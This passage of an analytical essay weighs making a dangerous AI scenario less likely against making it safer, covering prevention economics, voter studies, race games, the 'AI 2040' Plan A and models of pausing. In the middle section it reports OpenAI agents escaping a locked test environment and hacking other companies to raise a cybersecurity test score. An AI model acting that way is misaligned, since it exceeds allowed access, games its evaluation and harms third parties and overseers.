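Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published an article on how people deal with possible losses. They used the term self-protection for spending that makes a loss less likely, such as buying a better lock to prevent burglary, and self-insurance for spending that makes the loss smaller, such as keeping jewellery at the bank.

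If x is the spending on self-protection and y the spending on self-insurance, the expected loss is p(x) × L(y). Each small increase in x reduces the expected loss by −p′(x) × L(y) per unit spent, which is less when L is already small. In the AI example, the loss is the extra 40 points of risk that come with the hard scenario. The expected loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points, on top of a 10% risk that neither programme affects. Both programmes together reduce the expected loss by seven points, to 0.3 × 30 = 9. The comparison works only if the arrival of the hard scenario counts as the loss event. If the loss is the AI disaster itself, the engineers are also making it less likely, so both programmes are self-protection.

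Ehrlich and Becker were mainly interested in how these activities interact with insurance that people can buy. They showed that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, since both reduce the loss from a bad outcome. They also showed that market insurance and self-protection can be complements, contrary to the common view that insured people inevitably become careless.

This requires the insurer to reward care. Let W be a person's starting wealth, L the size of a possible loss, e the effort, in dollars, that she spends on preventing it, and p(e) the chance that it happens (notation from a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist). If she is fully insured at a fair premium, her wealth is W − p(e)L − e whether or not the loss happens. She does best to keep spending until another dollar of effort lowers the premium by exactly a dollar. If the insurer can't observe her effort, the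 premium stays the same and she has no financial reason to spend anything.

Nobody can buy insurance against human extinction, so the results about market insurance have no direct counterpart here. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the analysis to countries that cannot buy insurance, and reports a previously overlooked tendency to misallocate resources. The premium does have a rough counterpart, because people who work on prevention depend on voters or funders to notice what they achieve and pay for it.

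### Do voters reward prevention?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether US voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. It combined county data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It then checked whether the party did better in a county when either kind of spending had risen in the three years before the election, allowing for the county's usual voting pattern, national swings and the damage itself.

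Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. They found no significant effect for preparedness spending, with estimates close to zero. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

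Preparedness nonetheless appears to have saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so spending an extra $6.7 million saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimate that the total is about $15 per dollar when later cycles are counted, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation. They caution that this is an average, and that the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

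Voters might ignore preparedness because they can't see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra list this as a possible mechanism, but none of their tests isolates it. They found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Like preparedness, relief that went to public uses, such as clearing debris, was not rewarded. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, voters may have favoured relief over preparedness partly because they prefer direct payments to public goods. The study's data gave little support to two other explanations, that voters remember only election-year spending or credit the wrong administration.

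Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the inference that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had either raised spending on prevention or relief, by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes, or declined to raise it. Raising prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending.

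Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. They found eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all general-election referendums that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period. This is good evidence against widespread hostility to prevention but weak evidence that voters especially like it, because one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate to 73%.

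The two studies are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted after spending they may never have heard about, while Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done. Gilens and colleagues suspect that relief earns more votes because it follows a disaster that is already in the news, and that politicians mistake the silence about prevention for indifference. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained.

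Public attention can also change quickly. In a late 2006 poll that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions weren't identical, but the drop is large.

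Better information might not be enough if voters distrust the people who spend the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. The voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish an incumbent who spent more. But respondents in the 2021 survey didn't find the risk of corruption an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief.

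### What this means for people who fund AI work

These studies don't show that probability shifts get less credit than gains inside a scenario. The preparedness spending in Healy and Malhotra's data mostly made storms, floods and fires less damaging, without making storms rarer. A levee, for example, is closer to the engineers' work than to the diplomats'. Both AI programmes come before any disaster, so both resemble preparedness rather than relief, which has no counterpart if the disaster is extinction.

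The general difficulty that nobody sees the harm that didn't happen still applies here. Suppose the diplomats' work raises the chance of avoiding the hard scenario, a race, from 60% to 70%, and never causes a race. A funder who sees no race should then give only a one-in-seven chance that the diplomats prevented one. If a race happens and ends without a disaster, the chance that the engineers made the difference is only slightly higher, at one in six, again assuming that their work never causes a disaster.

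AI funders should have some advantages over voters. There are few of them, they compare projects for a living, and applicants can explain their reasoning to them at length. But Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on preparedness because thousands of counties have suffered floods and storms, and AI funders have no such record to learn from. They may end up rewarding whatever they can see, whether that is research papers or a signed treaty that changes nothing.

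One remedy is to judge a programme by its effect on forecasts. Even if the diplomats succeed completely, the hard scenario still arrives in 30% of futures, and in those futures a funder who looks only at the outcome will call their work a failure. She could instead ask independent forecasters to estimate the scenario's probability with and without the programme, once before the grant and again when the work is finished. Comparing only the before and after forecasts would credit the diplomats with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a chip shortage.

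## Can anyone change how likely a hard AI scenario is?

Leaving changes in a scenario's probability out of a calculation matters only if people can cause those changes. For years, many people who worried about AI assumed that no one could. They expected companies and governments to build powerful AI as fast as possible, whatever anyone else said, so they focused on making it safe.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged that assumption. She had spent months collecting the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI. Some thought an agreement would have to cover the whole world, including countries that are hard to talk to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and businesses like new technology, and feared that attempting it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies.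 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Grace replied that people were holding slowing AI to a stricter standard than technical alignment. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence and took each difficulty as a reason to try harder, but they gave up on slowing AI when it looked hard. She didn't think coordination was obviously much harder than building safe machines capable of taking over the world before anyone else built dangerous ones. She only tentatively favored slowing AI, and mainly asked people to think about it before ruling it out.

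She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Even when nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

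These examples are good evidence that people don't always build a valuable technology as fast as they can. They are weaker evidence that a campaign to slow AI would succeed, because Grace collected cases of restraint and didn't count failed attempts at it. Also, few of the technologies on her list attracted investment on the scale that AI does now.

### Is it a race that nobody can leave?

People often say that a company or country would put itself at too great a disadvantage by slowing down alone. Grace examined this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds, that player takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

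She then added a 50% chance that building destroys everything, costing each player ten units. One player's expected payoffs are now:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to race if both expect restraint, but both will race if they expect a race.

The chance of disaster, d, determines which kind of game they are in. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, so a player whose rival holds back should also hold back if d is above 45%. A player whose rival is building should build too unless d is above 90%. If each player lost a hundred units in a disaster instead of ten, the first threshold would fall to about 8%, but the second would stay at 90% because a rival who builds creates the danger anyway.

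So evidence that AI is dangerous could make both sides willing to stop racing if they stop together, but it is much less likely to make one side stop while the other continues. The game's payoffs are invented, and real companies disagree about d, but the game suggests that changing what a few decision-makers believe could change the outcome. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

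### What changed in the summer of 2026?

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

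On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asked for US support for international work on tools to pace "automated AI development" (CNN, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the employees wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing down in case it ever became necessary. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, goes further than that request.

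A short pause would do little to change when AI arrives. In Greenblatt's forecast, the chance that AI research has been fully automated rises by an average of about ten percentage points a year over the next five years. If every company lost two weeks, the chance of automation by any given date in that period would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. If only one company lost two weeks, the date might not change at all, because a competitor might automate AI research first.

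A pause of weeks can still make a scenario safer without changing when AI arrives. If OpenAI used the time to repair the controls that had failed, that was a within-scenario gain. The pause also showed that a leading company will stop training under some circumstances, which might make a joint pause easier to arrange later. But these circumstances were unusual, since OpenAI's own agents had just attacked other companies.

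The employees' statement could slow AI only if governments paid for the tools, the tools made an agreement possible, and the agreement slowed AI. Suppose the statement raised the chance that governments would pay for the tools by ten percentage points, and having the tools raised the chance of an agreement by ten points. The statement would then raise the chance of an agreement by one point. In the earlier example, an agreement that ruled out the hard scenario lowered the total risk from 26% to 10%, so raising the chance of an agreement by one point would lower the total risk by 0.16 points. That is less than half the reduction from the example's safety project, but organising a statement probably costs much less.

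Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the statement had changed the companies' position. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security, he said that until recently the companies had basically been planning to race at full speed, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan D. He found it very encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed their employees' request. But OpenAI's response, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, commits the company to very little. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, but didn't specify there how fast that would be. It also hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

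### Was it advocacy or the accident?

Altman attributed OpenAI's July pause to the breach, so its immediate cause is fairly clear. The employees' statement is harder to explain. It came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, about three weeks after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, and years after people like Grace began arguing for a slowdown, so we can't tell from the timing which of these led to it.

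The employees' statement expressed concern about automated AI development, while the accident involved agents breaking out of a cybersecurity test. If the accident had been the only cause, one might expect a statement mostly about security. The concern about automation comes from an older argument, so earlier research and advocacy probably supplied much of the content, even if the accident made more people willing to sign.

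Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes this as a deliberate strategy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready, so neither a plan nor a crisis achieves much alone.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI crisis serious enough to make governments act, and that having a plan ready would raise the chance of an agreement in such a crisis from 10% to 20%. Preparing the plan then raises the overall chance of an agreement by five percentage points. In the earlier example, this would lower the total risk by 0.8 points, twice as much as the safety project. If the chance of a crisis is only 10%, the plan would lower the risk by only 0.16 points. Before a crisis, the plan will look useless to anyone who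 judges it by its visible results.

Governments can change course quickly. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long review of the debate, points to the Covid pandemic, when lockdowns and trillions in cash payments went from unthinkable to official policy, and argues that the US government's response to Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. But in the pandemic, governments were reacting to deaths that were already happening, and a dangerous AI system might not cause a smaller disaster first. The July breach, though serious, led the company responsible to pause training, which is far short of an international agreement.

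Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about AI choose a set of triggers now, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics don't expect the triggers to occur and people worried about AI do. Zvi likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it. AI developers have already rushed past several things that people once considered obvious red lines.

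### What does Plan A propose?

*AI 2040* is the most detailed attempt to work out how governments could avoid an AI race. Its Plan A is the US–China agreement described earlier. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan's four principles as buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan begins with computer chips, which are easier to count than ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The governments would let these companies sell only to licensed buyers and would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The authors estimate that this would find about 98.5% of the chips. All these chips would go to data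 centres that both countries could audit.

A country that secretly kept the other 1.5% could still try to build superintelligence, but the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade. This is one reason the plan doesn't last indefinitely. Another is that agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

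Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data centre. Some would serve customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between chips would make these centres very inefficient for training new models. The others would do research and training, and everything they did would be public, so outside scientists could check whether developers were following the rules, and companies in other countries could learn the methods and catch up. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when it reached the level of the best human experts. Development would then pause while these systems helped solve alignment.

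If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would destroy the data centres built under it, so that the next race wouldn't begin with far more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. With a tenfold speedup, a transition to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about five weeks.

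### Where does the political will come from?

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan's scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Under the scenario's rule, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States makes only good choices while every other country acts in its own interest, even if that means trying to thwart the United States. The purpose was to work through the plan year by year and find out where it would fail. This can show whether a willing government could carry out the plan, but not how likely a government is to be willing.

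The scenario does describe how willingness might arise. By 2028, AI companies are spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, and AI dominates the presidential election. Several alarming incidents convince the US government that it has lost control of events. China agrees because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

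In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead when the slowdown ends. Inspections that can reveal cheating wouldn't give either country a reason to accept terms it dislikes. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that kept the United States ahead as an attempt to hold it back.

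Friedman also doubts that an American president could do what the scenario requires. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts would hear challenges from the owners. China could direct its companies more easily but would struggle to open its research to outsiders. He thinks the plan assumes that each country has the other's strengths as well as its own.

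*AI 2040* says little about how the US and China would settle disputes, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release, which Chinese regulators consider safe and American regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban. The critic expects governments to want better rules before they let a rival threaten their data centres. China may also see no need for a deal, since it is perhaps eight months behind in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production.

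A reply defending the plan argued that transparency would improve on the present situation even without a formal procedure for disputes. It added that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but the United States would have more. This answers only part of the objection, because both countries have to want a deal at the same time. They are most likely to do so if each thinks it might lose, or if both come to fear winning. Fear might work where a change in the lead doesn't because, in Grace's game, a high enough chance of disaster makes restraint the best choice for both players, as long as each expects the other to show restraint too.

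Political will could also grow and lead to something other than Plan A. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that politicians see AI and China as separate issues. If voters turned against AI companies, the reader argued, a president might find it simpler to nationalise them than to negotiate with Beijing. A rise in public concern therefore shouldn't count in full as a rise in the chance of Plan A.

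One participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the document was too strange to persuade policymakers. US Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same authors, according to Rodriguez and Cox, but reading that scenario is far from adopting the advice in *Plan A*.

Defenders reply that every alternative also depends on something unlikely. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, itself partly critical, repeats the Plan A authors' request that critics compare the plan with real alternatives. Zvi, who doesn't endorse Plan A, adds that peace agreements often look impossible until the day they are signed.

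### How likely is Plan A, and how much can people change that?

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%, and cites their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade is about 5%.

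These figures aren't enough for a funder to decide whether to support it, because they don't show how much a campaign would change the probability. A 10% forecast is consistent with a chance that stays at 10% whatever anyone does, but also with one that is 5% without a campaign and 15% with one. By Eli Lifland's estimates, each percentage point of probability that moves from an all-out race to Plan A lowers takeover risk by about 0.47 points, so a campaign that moved ten points would lower it by nearly five.

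Efforts could also do some good without fully succeeding. In the comments Zvi collected, Greenblatt writes that Plan A isn't likely to happen but is worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts the plan would work as written, but he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down superintelligence development altogether.

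Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to have almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because that would make an international agreement more likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox, another of his reasons is that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The first steps could include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting research to 20% of a company's computing power.

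Friedman's alternative also begins with modest steps, including crisis hotlines, limited inspections and an agreement between governments to notify each other of certain activities. He regards Plan A as a distant possibility at best, but he and Kokotajlo agree that governments should start with something smaller. These measures would change the odds of a hard scenario less than a ten-year delay would, but they don't all depend on China, and some would remain in place if the larger deal failed.

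### Where should the next person work?

Ord thought that professionals working on AI risk were already hedging strongly against early arrival. The commenter on his essay who wanted more work on lengthening timelines disagreed. The commenter wrote that many people study problems other than alignment on the assumption that there will be time to solve them, but almost no research reports discuss how to solve them if timelines are short. Even without assuming short timelines, the commenter leaned towards a pause as the best answer, but was less sure in that case because some research could be worth more if AI arrives late.

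Grace's argument is a reason to think work on slowing AI is neglected. If people dismissed it because of a double standard, they probably missed some good opportunities. But they may also have neglected it because they looked for opportunities and found few. The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of that explanation, since a leading company paused and more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow the industry. These events are weaker evidence that another advocate would make much difference, because they followed an accident.

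The case for working within scenarios is that progress there is easier to make and to check. A researcher can test a new way of detecting deception on a real model and find out within weeks whether it works, while a diplomat may spend ten years on an agreement that never happens. Many people in the field also trained in machine learning and would be beginners in politics. And even if Plan A has a 20% chance of happening, there is an 80% chance that other plans will be needed. Greenblatt's advice to put most effort into the plans with less political support fits this reasoning.

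The economic commentator Maxwell Tabarrok goes further, asking in an exchange that Zvi quotes what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. He argues that alignment has improved alongside AI's abilities, partly because customers want systems they can control. If he is right, safety researchers need advanced models to study, and much of the time gained by pausing before those models exist is wasted. Plan A's lead author, Thomas Larsen, replied that the plan would let AI improve quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only then, when researchers would have much better systems to work with.

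Lifland's estimates allow a rough comparison between making Plan D, the race, less likely and making it safer. He gives Plan D a probability of 25% and a takeover risk of 75%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall takeover risk as much as reducing the risk within Plan D by 1.9 points, to about 73%. With Larsen's 50% probability for Plan D, a reduction of 0.9 points would have the same effect as the shift. So a funder who could support either a thousand advocates or a thousand safety researchers should ask whether the advocates could raise the chance of Plan A from, say, 10% to 11% more easily than the researchers could reduce the risk within Plan D by that much.

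Nobody has a reliable answer, and it probably differs from person to person. An experienced alignment researcher with no interest in politics may do more good by continuing their research, especially on techniques that companies could use in a race. Someone who has worked in government and knows the people who would negotiate an agreement may be better placed to change how likely a hard scenario is.

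However, technical skill can also be useful for changing how likely a scenario is, not just for working within it. Plan A needs devices that can verify what a data centre is doing, equipment that prevents existing chips from training new models, and ways to audit a company without exposing its customers' data. Rodriguez and Cox list these as jobs for people who understand hardware. They estimate that the technology would initially cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, it should take one or two years to develop. But Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of the work haven't started or aren't on track.

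Engineers who build these tools would be working to make a hard scenario less likely, even if they never spoke to a politician. The tools would achieve little if governments never wanted an agreement. But if another accident suddenly made governments want one, they would need a way to check on each other, and their interest could fade before one was developed.

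## When does slowing AI make things worse?

Diplomacy did well in the invented example because every future it moved out of the hard scenario ended up in a scenario with a 10% risk of disaster. A real slowdown might move some of those futures into a worse scenario, where AI arrives later but chips have piled up, careful companies have lost their lead and new rivals have caught up.

Suppose this third scenario, the late race, starts with zero probability but would carry a 60% risk of disaster if it happened. A slowdown then moves ten percentage points of probability out of the hard scenario.

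| Where the ten points go | Hard (50% risk) | Easier (10% risk) | Late race (60% risk) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 40% | 60% | 0% | 26% |
| All to the easier scenario | 30% | 70% | 0% | 22% |
| Half to each | 30% | 65% | 5% | 24.5% |
| All to the late race | 30% | 60% | 10% | 27% |

The hard scenario becomes less likely by the same amount in each of the three slowdowns, but the total risk can fall by four points or rise by one. If h, e and b are the risks in the hard scenario, the easier scenario and the late race, and a share q of the moved probability goes to the easier scenario, the slowdown helps only when:

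q > (b − h) ÷ (b − e)

Here q has to be more than 20%. If the late race had a 90% risk, q would have to be more than 50%. Most arguments that slowing AI backfires amount to claims that b is high or q is low.

### Chips pile up

As Kokotajlo warned, computing power that builds up during a pause could make the next race faster. Bostrom adds that algorithms may improve in the meantime, and that people would have had less experience living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, which governments couldn't control.

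*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a model that includes this build-up of computing power. It covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, an illustrative figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Part of the risk comes from having capable AI in the world and grows every month, and the rest comes from each advance to stronger AI. Safety research lowers both parts. Computing power doubles every six months whether or not the company pauses.

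Suppose the company pauses for a year near the start and moves its research computing power to safety. By the end of the pause, it has four times as much computing power. If it goes back to using half of that to make AI more capable, its capability research runs twice as fast as before. On Gan's parameters, the remaining development then takes about ten months instead of more than sixteen, which leaves less time for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the company instead uses only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, it can follow the original schedule, and the chance is 15%. The comparison is approximate because the two pauses start six weeks apart, but the faster restart loses only about five of the 60 percentage points by which the pause could reduce the risk.

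This result depends partly on the assumption in Gan's model that the danger of an advance is determined by how far AI moves, not how fast. Someone who thinks sudden jumps are dangerous in themselves, because institutions can't adjust in time, should expect a larger loss.

Developers could reduce the loss by restarting slowly, and governments could stop the chips from piling up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that acts on chips, computing clusters and supply chains to prevent training runs above agreed thresholds. This would avoid a build-up if it limited making or installing chips, but not if it blocked only large training runs, because the chips would then be ready for use when the pause ended.

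### Careful developers lose their lead

Developers who worry about safety are the most likely to slow down voluntarily. Regulation can also slow careful developers more than others. A law aimed at "AGI companies" might restrict firms with large safety teams and miss a competitor that claims to be building ordinary software. The developers at the frontier would then be less careful on average.

The time a careful leader has depends on how quickly others can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. But a rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

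Gan also finds that if the rival keeps racing, a monthly cap on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that at least one of the two countries does. Requiring companies to do their research with older models has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability, and Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay over the whole period instead.

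A leader can gain more time by making its work harder to copy, for example through better security against theft. In Gan's model, anything that slows the rival's research or the spread of ideas lengthens the time the rival needs to catch up.

### More rivals reach the frontier

A delay gives more companies and countries time to build dangerous AI. If each developer that succeeds has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. An agreement would also need more signatories, and each developer would probably have a smaller lead over the next, leaving less time for safety work.

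But slower progress also gives governments more time to see and respond to smaller accidents, which could reduce the pressure to race. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the delay is and how many competitors are already near the frontier. A one-year delay may not be long enough for any new country to reach the frontier, while a twenty-year delay could be long enough for several. If several American companies are already within months of each other, a short delay may not make competition much worse.

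### Authoritarian governments gain ground

Forethought worries that late arrival of AI could lead to Chinese dominance, and an American slowdown that China didn't join could make that more likely. Bostrom adds that slowing AI could concentrate power more at home. If a pause exempted national security, AI work might move into the military, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Stricter enforcement would make cheating on a worldwide ban harder, but an agency strong enough to enforce one might push the world towards totalitarianism.

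A joint pause avoids giving the lead to a rival, provided that both countries keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a pause in which both countries stop making AI more capable, continue their safety research and pay to monitor each other. Their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. The country that is behind would need twelve months to reach the frontier if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it restarted after two years. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring a restart takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

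In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If each country also commits to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years. Gan's calculation uses invented national payoffs, so it can't show that Plan A would fail. But it gives the negotiators a reason to limit computing power as well as training, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

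### The world waits longer with its other dangers

During a delay, people remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and misuse of existing AI, and more advanced AI might help prevent some of these. At the background risk of 0.1% a year used earlier, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk to the futures it affects. In the three-scenario example, those futures have a combined probability of 10%, so the total risk rises by only about 0.1 points, which is small compared with the four points saved if all of them move to the easier scenario. The background risk would have to be nearly 6% a year to cancel the saving.

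The risk might not stay at 0.1%, however. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. Waiting ten years with such systems in use could therefore be more dangerous than waiting ten years now.

People may also disagree about which risks are worth taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching superintelligence with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Developers who care mostly about their own survival should accept higher risks. Giving them better safety techniques might lead them to launch a system they would otherwise hold back, so it wouldn't always reduce the total risk.

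### Bostrom's case against a long wait

Waiting does much more harm if we count ordinary deaths, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model has two options, launching immediately or never. With the lifespans given earlier, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching increases people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The version that allows for waiting needs a formula. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. Launching after t years gives an average person this many more years of life:

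E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance of a successful launch and by 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), or immediately if the risk is already lower. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, while one that starts at 20% takes about eight months.

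The next table shows how Bostrom's best waiting time changes as he adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
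| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait before launch because it makes distant centuries of life less attractive compared with the years people already expect to have. The prospect of a better life after launch shortens the wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would shorten it further, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

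The choice of whose interests to count makes an even larger difference. Someone who cares only about civilisation's survival can replace the 2.5% yearly death rate with the 0.1% background risk and assume little danger after a successful launch. With a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom planned to analyse this impersonal perspective but left it for future work. He says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

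In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding AI up, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects partly as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts. The two may disagree more about the level of risk than about ethics, because the best choice in Bostrom's model is also to wait more than a decade if the risk is 80% and falls by 10% a year.

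### Which months are worth most?

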